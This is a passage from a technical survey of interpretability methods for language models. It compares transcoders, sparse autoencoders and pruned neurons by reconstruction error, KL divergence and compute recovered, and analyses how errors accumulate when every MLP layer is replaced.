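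Dunefsky and colleagues also tested a single replacement on a specific task. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small gives more probability to two-digit endings above 37, and earlier research had traced much of this behaviour to the MLP in layer 10. They replaced that MLP with a transcoder, kept only its $k$ most variable features and set the others to zero. They scored the result on 100 such prompts by how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones. With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder did better than the original MLP restricted to the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because it raised the probability of all years about equally. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, but even the complete transcoder didn't recover all of it. A shortfall on prompts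 this specific would barely affect an average over general web text.

### Skip connections

A later comparison was less favourable to the plain transcoder. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, EleutherAI researchers trained skip transcoders, with the linear skip connection, and SAEs on MLP outputs. On the smallest model they also trained plain transcoders. All used TopK, and training ran for 8 billion tokens, over 100 times as many as in the 2024 study. The table shows the percentage rise in loss on 500,000 tokens of web text. If the original loss is 3 nats, a 1% rise is 0.03 nats.

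| Model | Features per layer | L0 per layer | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | not given | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | not given | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | not given | 0.53% |

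The skip transcoder has the lowest degradation in every row. The plain transcoder did worse than the SAE in both of its rows, the reverse of the 2024 result. The two comparisons used different learning rates, activation functions and amounts of training, any of which could explain the reversal. The plain transcoder's loss was also higher with 64 active features than with 32, though more features should allow a better fit, so the training run with 64 may have gone badly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) concludes from these experiments that plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and that the skip connection fixes this.

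The skip transcoder's advantage over the SAE varies between layers. In Pythia-160M it beat the SAE at all six layers tested, but by only 0.1 points at two of them. In Gemma 2 2B it raised the loss by 0.5% at each of four layers, compared with 1.1–2.1% for the SAE. In Llama 3.2 1B it was better at five layers and matched the SAE at three.

The results for the two larger models look coarsely rounded. Every Llama figure is a multiple of 0.5%, and the Gemma figures are also about half a point apart, which suggests that the software computed the losses at low numerical precision. All five Llama improvements are a single step of 0.5 points. They all go in the same direction, so they are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

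A lower loss doesn't mean that the features explain more, because the skip connection reproduces part of the MLP's output with an ordinary matrix, which is not sparse and which nobody has broken down into features. To separate the two contributions, researchers would need to measure how well a linear map does without any features. The EleutherAI study proposes this comparison as future work. *SAEBench* warns more generally that small gains in the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity don't necessarily bring better representations.

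### Recent open releases

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the largest open collection of this kind, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) measures the rise in loss for the SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, leaving out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. For the transcoders, it instead reports results from attribution graphs and FVU, and finds that skip connections lower the FVU.

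They also trained some of the dictionaries directly on KL divergence. After ordinary training, a short second phase minimises

$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

where MSE is the squared reconstruction error and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL term. The factor $\alpha$ rescales the KL term to the same size as the reconstruction error, and training treats it as a constant. With $\beta = 1$ the two goals therefore count equally, whatever their original units. This rewards a dictionary for preserving what later layers use, but it also makes the KL divergence a less independent test, because the dictionary has now been optimised for it.

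More recently, Delisle and Tan measured how much the loss rose when they inserted their residual-stream SAEs into nine open models, one SAE at a time. The increase was about 0.08 nats on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, 0.09 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.12 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.24 on Pythia-6.9B. As a share of the original loss, it ranged from 2% on GPT-2 to 8% on Pythia-6.9B.

On Pythia-160M their SAE raised the loss by 4%, compared with about 1% for the EleutherAI study's SAEs on MLP outputs. The comparison is rough because the dictionaries and test texts differ, but it fits what McDougall and colleagues found within one collection. Their residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the loss more than those for MLP or attention outputs, although the FVU was roughly the same for all three. An SAE on the residual stream distorts the combined output of all earlier layers, so the same relative error raises the loss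 more.

Delisle and Tan also tried removing the single dominant direction from the activations before the SAE and restoring it exactly afterwards. This cut the rise in loss by 44% on Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 11% on each of the other eight models.

### Pretraining compute recovered

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposed interpreting a loss differently, by the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss. This measure, pretraining compute recovered, needs no ablation baseline. Substituting the 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, but the resulting loss could be reached with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

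The two numbers are compatible because loss falls steeply early in training and very slowly near the end. An increase in loss of a few hundredths of a nat may therefore undo an improvement that took most of the model's training to achieve.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that breaks up a network's weights instead of imitating its layers. The researchers split the 24 attention and MLP weight matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, 205 pieces per token had an importance above zero.

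They then ran the model with different selections of pieces and looked up when the original model had passed the same validation loss during its own training:

| Pieces kept | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
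| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise of 0.01 nats is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute, and a rise of 0.13 nats to losing 73%. We learn little about a sparse explanation from the result for all pieces, because it leaves out only the small remainder that the pieces don't cover. When Bushnaq and colleagues reduce or remove the unimportant pieces, the model recovers 8–27% of the compute. The 27% comes from the random strengths, which leave even a piece of zero importance at half strength on average. With only the roughly 205 important pieces, the model recovers about 12%.

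Bushnaq and colleagues say that their result compares favourably with the 10% for GPT-4, because they decompose a whole model and the SAE replaced only one layer's activations. That difference does favour them, but other differences make the comparison unreliable. The researchers trained their pieces to reproduce the model's output, while the SAE learned only to reconstruct activations. GPT-4 is also much larger than their 67-million-parameter model, and nobody knows whether 10% is equally hard to reach at both sizes.

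Bushnaq and colleagues note that the measure also depends on how efficiently each original model was trained. If developers train a small model for much longer than is efficient, its loss barely changes towards the end, so even a slight increase in loss is equivalent to losing a large share of its training compute. The same increase would be equivalent to losing a much smaller share in a model whose loss was still falling quickly.

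Finally, the definitions may differ. Bushnaq and colleagues took the compute from the original model's training curve. The GPT-4 figure refers to the compute needed to train a model of comparable loss. If that means the most efficient such model, the same degradation would produce a lower percentage, because an efficient smaller model could reach a given loss with less compute than the original had used when it reached that loss.

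## When reconstruction error and output error disagree

One transcoder can reconstruct an MLP's output more closely than another and still change the model's predictions more. This can happen because FVU weights errors of the same size equally in every direction, while later layers respond strongly to some directions and barely to others.

### Sensitivity to different directions

Let $d = \hat{y} - y$ be the error at one token, $p$ the original next-token distribution and $q_d$ the distribution after the error. The KL divergence is zero when $d = 0$ and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there and no first-order term. For small errors the leading term is quadratic:

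$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_d) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top F\,d, \qquad F = J^\top\bigl(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\bigr)J$$

Here $J$ holds the effect of each component of the MLP's output on each token's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes in each direction. The prediction has low sensitivity to a direction if later layers don't use it, if it shifts all logits equally, or if it affects only tokens with negligible probability.

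Suppose an MLP's output has just two dimensions and $F = \text{diag}(10,\ 0.1)$:

| Error $d$ | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.0125 |

The first two errors are equally large, but one does 100 times as much damage. The third has 25 times the squared error of the first but a quarter of its KL divergence.

If $F$ were the same at every token, the average KL divergence would be about $\tfrac{1}{2}\text{tr}(FC)$, where $C = \mathbb{E}[dd^\top]$ describes how large the errors are in each direction. The average squared error is $\text{tr}(C)$. Two transcoders whose errors have the same mix of directions therefore rank in the same order on both measures.

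$F$ also changes from token to token. If only two next tokens are possible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the sensitivity to the difference between their logits is $p(1-p)$. A model that gives "Austin" and "Houston" 50% each has a sensitivity of 0.25, while one that gives "Austin" 99% has a sensitivity of 0.0099. The same small error in the logit difference therefore produces about 25 times as much KL divergence in the first model.

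The formula holds only for small errors, and a transcoder that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained makes errors too large for it. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved the residual stream of GPT-2 small progressively further from its original value. The KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. So the formula explains why the two measures can disagree, but it can't reliably convert one into the other.

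### Early studies of autoencoder errors

The disagreement first attracted attention in work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee replaced the residual stream of GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstruction, one layer at a time. He then replaced it with a random point at the same distance from the original, so the squared error was the same. The SAE's reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point. The gap remained when he replaced only one token's activation, so it did not come from errors building up across positions. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

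Gurnee called the errors "pathological", but the choice of baseline could explain much of the gap. The expected KL divergence from an error in a random direction depends on the average sensitivity over all dimensions. In the two-dimensional example that average is 5.05, so a random error of length 0.1 has an expected KL divergence of 0.025, half that of an error of the same length along the sensitive axis. A real residual stream has hundreds of dimensions or more. If the model uses only some of them heavily, most of a random error will lie along the others.

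Lee and Heimersheim therefore reran the test with more realistic errors. In one version, they drew two synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference between them as the direction of the error. In another, they used the difference between two real activations from other texts. On about 2 million tokens, both baselines gave an average KL divergence much closer to the SAE's than random noise did. At layer 6 the SAE and the synthetic baseline were nearly equal, but the match varied considerably between layers. SAE errors therefore seem fairly ordinary compared with other errors that resemble real variation in the activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) similarly found that the model was more sensitive to changes towards activations it had generated itself than to changes in random directions.

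Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what the errors consist of by trying to predict each error from the activation that the SAE had received. They used existing residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically around half. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with linear predictors explaining 70–95% of the variance in its squared length.

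This splits the error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. The two parts seem to differ in kind. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE trained on the linear part reconstructed its target better (an FVU of about 54% against 59%), and its features were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. The researchers suggest that the linear part contains features the first SAE had not yet learned. In the middle layers, larger SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error.

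Despite these differences, the two parts worsened the model's output by similar amounts relative to their size. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the increase in cross-entropy this removed. The improvement was roughly what each part's size predicted, though perhaps slightly larger for the linear part. For this split, then, squared error was a reasonable guide to the effect on the output.

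Nobody appears to have repeated either study on transcoders. The result might well differ, because a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input and replaces only one contribution to the residual stream. Gurnee found a smaller gap for attention outputs, which is some reason to expect a smaller gap for transcoders too.

### Pruned neurons and transcoders

In 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski directly compared transcoders with the original MLP neurons. Earlier work had given some reason to expect the neurons to do well. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons could almost fully account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, in a circuit as sparse as those built from SAE features.

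Shabalin and Piotrowski keep the $k$ most active neurons in each layer at each token and set the rest to zero, with $k$ equal to 32, 64 or 128. The neurons in these models can have large positive or negative activations, so they count the two signs as separate units. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and writing direction $w_i$, the pruned output is

$$y_k = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i\,w_i$$

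They then compare four versions of the reconstruction:

| Correction | Reconstruction $\hat{y}$ |
|---|---|
| None | $y_k$ |
| Linear | $W y_k + b$ |
| Linear and skip | $W y_k + b + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ |
| Linear, skip and rank-1 | as above, plus a learned rank-1 term for each active neuron |

The neurons can still serve as units of explanation after the linear correction. Since $W y_k = \sum a_i (W w_i)$, the correction only changes the direction each neuron writes in. The skip term, however, bypasses the sparse units, as it does in a skip transcoder.

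The study compares the corrections with openly available transcoders, mainly on Gemma 3 4B, and reports the same pattern on other models, including some from the Llama and Qwen families. The per-layer transcoders have between 19 and 154 active features per token at a layer two thirds of the way through each model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the corrections for 10,000 steps on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and tested both methods on 200 batches from the same collection, excluding the first two positions of each sequence.

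Without a correction, the neurons on Gemma 3 4B had both a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. This agrees with the earlier finding by Ameisen and colleagues that neurons are worse than transcoders on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the high FVU comes from an extra normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP. If this step rescales the pruned output $\hat{y}$ to the length of the original output $y$, the relative squared error becomes $2 - 2\cos(y, \hat{y})$, which exceeds 1 whenever the cosine similarity is below 0.5.

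With the linear correction, the neurons' KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, while their FVU remained higher. Adding the skip and rank-1 terms lowered the FVU further but left the KL divergence about the same. The paper is inconsistent about how far the FVU fell. According to the main text, the extra terms close only some of the gap to the transcoders. But an appendix places the transcoders between the linear version and the skip version, which would mean that neurons with a skip connection have a lower FVU than the transcoders as well as a lower KL divergence. Both accounts are consistent with the result for the linear correction alone.

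Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the most active neurons already contain what the model needs for its predictions, and that transcoders use some of their capacity on structure that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on. Elsewhere in the paper, they say "much" of the capacity rather than "some".

### The effect of training on KL divergence

One objection to this comparison is that the neuron corrections were trained directly on the measure on which they did better. Their training loss combined FVU and KL divergence, with the KL term scaled to match the FVU term, while transcoders normally train on reconstruction error alone.

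This could explain both halves of the result. Suppose a replacement for the two-dimensional MLP above must make either the error (0.1, 0) or the error (0, 0.5). Training on squared error selects the first, and training on KL divergence selects the second. The second replacement then has a lower KL divergence and a higher squared error, although both had the same options. A similar pattern appears beyond neurons, in features learned directly from KL divergence. Lee and Heimersheim note that SAEs trained end to end, to preserve the model's final output, generally have a high squared error and a low KL divergence.

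The corrections also had the advantage of being trained and tested on text from the same collection, while the transcoders came from several sources with their own training texts. Two experiments would help to separate the causes: training the neuron correction on FVU alone, and giving a transcoder the same linear correction with the same loss and text. The comparison includes neither, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the training objective.

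However, training on KL divergence can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed linear map can't restore information that pruning has removed. If the corrected neurons predict well, the few dozen neurons kept at each layer must have contained the necessary information in a form that a linear map can use. That supports the claim that a small number of neurons is enough for most predictions, but it doesn't show that transcoder features would do worse under the same conditions.

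Some of Shabalin and Piotrowski's own transcoders also rank differently on the two measures, and the paper mentions no KL term in their training. These are their results on about a million tokens of held-out text, with the FVU measured at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

| Transcoder | L0 at layer 22 | FVU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 64 | 16.6% | 0.77 |
| Standard TopK | 32 | 19.5% | 1.29 |
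| TopK, encoder initialised at neuron directions | 32 | 20.9% | 1.16 |
| TopK, each feature tied to one neuron | 32 | 22.1% | 1.15 |
| TopK, features pulled towards small groups of neurons | 32 | 21.3% | 1.38 |
| Gemma Scope 2, sparser version | 47 | 15.6% | 4.59 |
| Gemma Scope 2, denser version | 154 | 10.6% | 1.23 |

Among the four TopK transcoders with 32 active features, the one whose features are tied to neurons has the highest FVU and the lowest KL divergence. Its FVU is 13% higher than the standard version's, and its KL divergence is 11% lower. These differences are modest, and each method has only one value. The version whose features are pulled towards groups of neurons did worse than the standard version on both measures, so keeping features close to neurons does not always help.

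The Gemma Scope figures are less useful here, although they look more dramatic. Their FVU is measured on the MLP's output after the extra normalisation step, so it isn't comparable with the others. The test text also comes from the dataset the other transcoders trained on. It is also unclear whether the KL divergence was measured with only layer 22's MLP replaced or with every MLP replaced. The second seems more likely, because the values are very large for a single layer and the study trained exactly five transcoders on all layers of this model. If so, differences at other layers could also explain why the rankings disagree.

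### Structure that predictions do not need

The neuron corrections offer a cleaner test, because all three trained versions used the same objective and the same text. The skip and rank-1 terms reduced the reconstruction error without bringing the predictions closer to the original network's, so part of each MLP's output must matter little for average predictions. Engels and colleagues, by contrast, found that linearly predictable error does damage in proportion to its size. The results may differ because the linear correction had already been trained to reduce KL divergence, so the error left for the skip term was probably in directions that affect the predictions less.

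Concluding that the extra structure in transcoders is equally dispensable requires further evidence, so Shabalin and Piotrowski look at which features match a single neuron in both their reading and writing directions. These neuron features account for over half of all feature activations in the late layers of most of the transcoders they studied. In the Gemma Scope transcoders tested, they also account for nearly all of the transcoders' agreement with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. The other features look more arbitrary. In TopK transcoders, many stayed close to their random starting directions, and most did not reappear when training started from a different random seed.

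The evidence from repeated training depends on the type of transcoder. With about 262,000 features at layer 22, a TopK transcoder had 14,000 features that matched a neuron and 21,000 that recurred in a second run. A JumpReLU transcoder of the same size had 13,000 that matched a neuron and 67,000 that recurred, so at least four fifths of its recurring features did not match a neuron. The researchers do not explain this group. Recurring features are less likely to be accidents, but they might still have little effect on predictions.

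Transcoders also pick out specific concepts that neurons do not. For 1,500 common word pairs such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron in Gemma 3 4B that best detected each pair, then checked the text on which each was most active. That text contained the right pair in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and 0% for neurons. The researchers are unsure how far the original model represents these pairs as separate units. Even if it does, each pair is rare, so losing one would barely change an average KL divergence over web text. The comparison therefore supports "some" better than "much", and only for predictions on text like FineWeb.

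### Choosing between the measures

FVU is best suited to work on a particular layer. It shows where a transcoder reconstructs poorly, and researchers can use it to compare versions of the same design at the same point in the same model. It also increases when the reconstruction leaves out information that doesn't affect the model's output on the test text but might affect it on another prompt.

KL divergence is the better measure for choosing a replacement model that has to reproduce the original's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski prioritise it, arguing that a replacement should explain the behaviour on its own. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from 2026, similarly recommends tests of the model's output as the main criterion for accepting an SAE. In its experiments on the middle layers of language models, variance explained could improve with scale at a fixed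 sparsity while the model's behaviour was less well preserved. This happened because the variance of the activations grew, which makes the same error look smaller.

A low KL divergence is not enough for tracing a computation on one prompt, because when FVU is high, more of the MLP's output is left in the local replacement model's error terms. For example, attribution graphs built from the pruned neurons scored lower than those built from Gemma Scope transcoders, even though the pruned neurons had better KL divergence.

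The choice also depends on the training objective. KL divergence is a fairly independent check on a transcoder trained only on reconstruction. For one trained partly on KL divergence, like some Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, researchers learn more from FVU or from perturbing the model internally.

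## How errors accumulate when every layer is replaced

When researchers replace every MLP at once, each transcoder after the first receives an input that earlier errors have altered. The final prediction then depends on how errors from different layers combine, which neither FVU nor a single-layer test measures.

### The deviation from one layer to the next

Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream entering layer $\ell$ of the original model, and $\tilde{x}_\ell$ the stream at the same point in the replacement model. Attention moves information between tokens, so both stand for the vectors at all positions stacked together. The deviation is $d_\ell = x_\ell - \tilde{x}_\ell$. Write $g_\ell$ for everything the original layer adds to the stream, attention and MLP together, and $\hat{g}_\ell$ for what the replacement layer adds. Then

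$$d_{\ell+1} = d_\ell + \bigl[g_\ell(x_\ell) - \hat{g}_\ell(x_\ell)\bigr] + \bigl[\hat{g}_\ell(x_\ell) - \hat{g}_\ell(\tilde{x}_\ell)\bigr]$$

The first bracket compares the two layers on the original input. Their attention is identical there, so the difference is just the reconstruction error $e_\ell = y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell$. The other bracket is the replacement layer's response to the altered input. For a small deviation this is about $J_\ell d_\ell$, where the matrix $J_\ell$ holds the derivatives of $\hat{g}_\ell$, so

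$$d_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\,d_\ell + e_\ell$$

The identity matrix $I$ appears because the residual stream carries the old deviation forward even if the layer doesn't respond to it at all.

Both models start from the same token vectors, so $d_1 = 0$. For a network of three layers, applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$d_4 \approx e_3 + (I + J_3)\,e_2 + (I + J_3)(I + J_2)\,e_1$$

and for $L$ layers

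$$d_{L+1} \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P_\ell\,e_\ell, \qquad P_\ell = (I + J_L)\cdots(I + J_{\ell+1})$$

with $P_L = I$. The final deviation is a sum of every layer's error, each transformed by all the layers after it. Its average squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert d_{L+1} \rVert^2 \approx \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert P_\ell e_\ell \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{\ell < m} \mathbb{E}\,\langle P_\ell e_\ell,\, P_m e_m \rangle$$

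If the transformed errors point in unrelated directions, the second sum is close to zero and the squared lengths add, as they do for independent noise, so $n$ errors of equal length produce a deviation about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as one of them. If they all point the same way, the deviation is $n$ times as long. Errors in opposing directions can cancel.

Suppose a network has 17 replaced layers and each adds an error of length 1. The table shows the length of the final deviation if each later layer shrinks an existing deviation by 10%, keeps its length the same, or enlarges it by 10%, without changing its direction.

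| Directions of the errors | Shrinks by 10% | No change | Grows by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 2.3 | 4.1 | 10.8 |
| Average cosine similarity of 0.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 16.4 |
| All the same | 8.3 | 17 | 40.5 |

The per-layer errors are equally large in all nine cases, yet the results differ by a factor of about 18. Even a weak tendency for the errors to point in the same direction makes a large difference, because 17 errors form 136 pairs.

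Errors from different layers point in similar directions when the transcoders share a bias. Zhuo and colleagues note that the L1 penalty in early SAEs shrinks the activations of features that stay active, and the same penalty should make a transcoder's reconstructions too small in norm. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same concept, like the chain of seven Copenhagen features, each transcoder then underestimates its MLP's output in roughly the same direction. A concept too rare for any of the dictionaries to represent would have a similar effect.

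Later layers can amplify a deviation by adding more of it to the residual stream. On the Dallas prompt, a slight excess in the "Houston" direction might activate features that increase it further. Normalisation instead reduces the effect of earlier errors as the stream grows. The network rescales the stream before each attention and MLP step, so an error of fixed length makes up a smaller share of the input to later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the stream does grow in the late layers of models without Gemma 3's extra normalisation step, such as Qwen 3. But the neurons' activations grow too, so late MLPs may add larger errors of their own.

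This makes it hard to find the most damaging layer from FVU alone. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, FVU was highest in the middle layers. But FVU measures error relative to the size of each layer's output, whereas the sum above contains the errors at their actual size. An error in layer 3 of that model also passes through 33 more layers, while an error in the last layer passes through none.

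### Transcoders on altered inputs

The linear approximation treats a layer's response to a deviation as smooth, but a small change in the input can switch a sparse feature on or off. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and the original input gives it a value of 1.05. If the deviation lowers this value by 0.1, to below the threshold, the activation drops from 1.05 to zero, a change about ten times as large as the deviation. With a plain ReLU, the activation could change by at most 0.1.

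TopK allows only a fixed number of features to be active, so a deviation that strengthens one feature can push out another whose own input has hardly changed. A feature that activates wrongly also writes a direction that represents a real concept. Later layers probably react more strongly to this than to random noise, as Lee and Heimersheim found for realistic changes to GPT-2's residual stream.

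Training does little to prevent these mistakes. The transcoders learn from the original network's activations, but in the replacement model they receive inputs that Ameisen and colleagues describe as "off-distribution". A low FVU shows that a transcoder gives the right output for the original inputs, but the transcoder's output may still change in the wrong way when those inputs change.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder and the MLP it imitates respond to small changes in their input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two matrices of derivatives had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. At that similarity, even the best rescaling of the transcoder's response to a deviation in a random direction would leave about 91% of the squared change in the MLP's output unmatched. The transcoder may well fail to counteract a deviation that the original MLP would have counteracted.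 One way to separate this problem from ordinary reconstruction error is to run the same transcoders on both original and altered inputs.

PLTs and CLTs spread such mistakes differently. Let $\delta^{\ell}$ be the difference between the feature activations at layer $\ell$ on the original input and on the altered one. Compared with the original run, the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ then falls short by

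$$\text{PLT:}\quad e^{\ell} + W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,\delta^{\ell} \qquad\qquad \text{CLT:}\quad e^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\delta^{\ell'}$$

In a PLT, a feature that wrongly activates changes one layer's output directly and affects later layers only through the residual stream. In a CLT, such a feature can write directly to every later layer, so one mistake at an early layer can produce related errors throughout the network. The rule for $d_{\ell+1}$ in a CLT therefore needs extra terms for the deviations at all earlier layers.

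The CLT design also has an advantage, because its late reconstructions draw partly on features that read the stream early, before much error had built up. Its chains of features are also shorter, so they have fewer links that can break. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. The derivation doesn't show which of these effects is stronger, so finding out requires running both designs and comparing them.

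Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all layers together, which is simple when the original network has already supplied every layer's input. In an uncorrected run, however, the output of layer 1 depends on which of its features make the ranking, and the ranking depends on later layers that haven't run yet. A CLT that uses this method would need another selection rule for such runs, such as a fixed threshold for each feature.

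### Anthropic's test on an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues published the best-known result for full replacement in March 2025. Their 18-layer language model has no MLP in its first layer, so the CLTs they trained for it have 17 layers. Each CLT had between 300,000 and 10 million features in total. They tested the full replacement model without adding any errors back.

Ameisen and colleagues randomly sampled prompts from an open dataset of the kind of text used in pretraining, which Barez and colleagues identify as the Pile. To avoid what they call "boring" tokens, Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts for which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. They then counted how often the replacement model ranked the same token first. This filter probably makes the test harder than one on ordinary text, because a small error can more easily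 change a prediction the original model was unsure about.

The largest CLT matched the original on 50% of the prompts. Smaller CLTs did worse, but they also trained for fewer steps, so dictionary size alone doesn't explain the difference. The 50% is low given that the largest CLT's normalised reconstruction error was only about 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues call the test "hard" because a single mistake anywhere in the computation can ruin the result. As a rough illustration, if each of the 17 layers independently had a 96% chance of preserving the right answer, all of them would preserve it about half the time.

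They ran the same test with two other replacements:

- **Per-layer transcoders** matched the original less often than CLTs with the same total number of features. At equal feature counts the CLT is a much bigger network, with 153 decoder matrices instead of 17. But according to *The Circuits Research Landscape* by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), a joint report from several interpretability groups, CLTs also gave better replacement models when the two had the same computing budget.
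- **Thresholded neurons** are the model's own neurons, with every activation below a cutoff set to zero. A low enough cutoff keeps all the neurons and reproduces the original exactly, so the comparison makes sense only at similar sparsity or interpretability. Ameisen and colleagues varied the cutoff and marked where the neurons became about as interpretable as features. The transcoders had the better trade-off.

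The neurons in this baseline had no trained correction. When Shabalin and Piotrowski later added a linear one, the ranking on KL divergence reversed. The earlier result therefore shows that simply deleting weak activations works badly, but not how well neurons could do with some training.

Matching half of the original network's predictions is impressive for a model with every MLP replaced by sparse features, but the model's answer on any given prompt may still differ from the original's.

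### Full replacement in open models

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 12-layer GPT-2 small with a PLT. On a sample of web text, the loss rose from 3.59 nats to 4.23, so the model typically gave the true next token about 47% less probability. They considered this decent fidelity, but one of them cautioned in an online discussion of the work that replacing several MLPs at once degrades the model much more than replacing one.

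Leaving the first and last MLPs intact lowered the loss by 0.17 nats, to 4.06. That is 27% of the 0.64-nat rise from replacing every MLP, although the two layers are only a sixth of the MLPs. They probably matter for different reasons, since an error in the first layer passes through the whole network while an error in the last acts directly on the prediction. The experiment changed both together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) also found that errors built up more when early layers were among those replaced.

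Later results use different measures:

| Model | Replacement | Result with every MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | PLTs (2024) | Loss of 4.23 nats, up from 3.59 |
| GPT-2 | Skip PLTs | KL divergence of 0.33 |
| GPT-2 | The same skip PLTs after fine-tuning | KL divergence of 0.20 |
| GPT-2 small | CLT, 589,824 features in total | 59% token accuracy |
| 18-layer Anthropic model | CLT, 10 million features in total | 50% top-1 agreement on filtered prompts |

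Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put a skip PLT into every layer of GPT-2 at once, with no error correction, and measured the KL divergence before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the whole set on an equally weighted mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence. KL divergence fell by about two fifths, but the average FVU rose slightly, from 22.6% to 23%.

This result is the clearest evidence in these studies that accumulation depends on more than the size of each layer's error. Because the transcoders ran together during fine-tuning, their errors could have come to cancel each other or shifted into directions that don't affect later layers. The encoders could also have adapted to altered inputs. We can't tell from this result which of these happened.

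The skip connections may contribute to accumulation, because any deviation in $x$ passes through the linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ without having to activate a feature. In the same report, the researchers who tested the design suspect that it carries errors forward from earlier layers and amplifies them, though they infer this from attribution graphs rather than from uncorrected runs. The original MLP would also respond to a changed input, so the skip term may be correctly imitating part of that response.

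The 59% comes from *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire. Its CLT had 49,152 features per layer and an L0 of 79, apparently in total, after training on 100 million tokens. Goodfire doesn't define "token accuracy" or explain the procedure, but it calls the result consistent with the one from Ameisen and colleagues, so the figure is probably the share of tokens on which the full replacement model agrees with GPT-2. GPT-2 small has fewer layers in which errors can build up, and Goodfire doesn't mention filtering out easy tokens, so the result is not evidence that the smaller CLT is better than Anthropic's.

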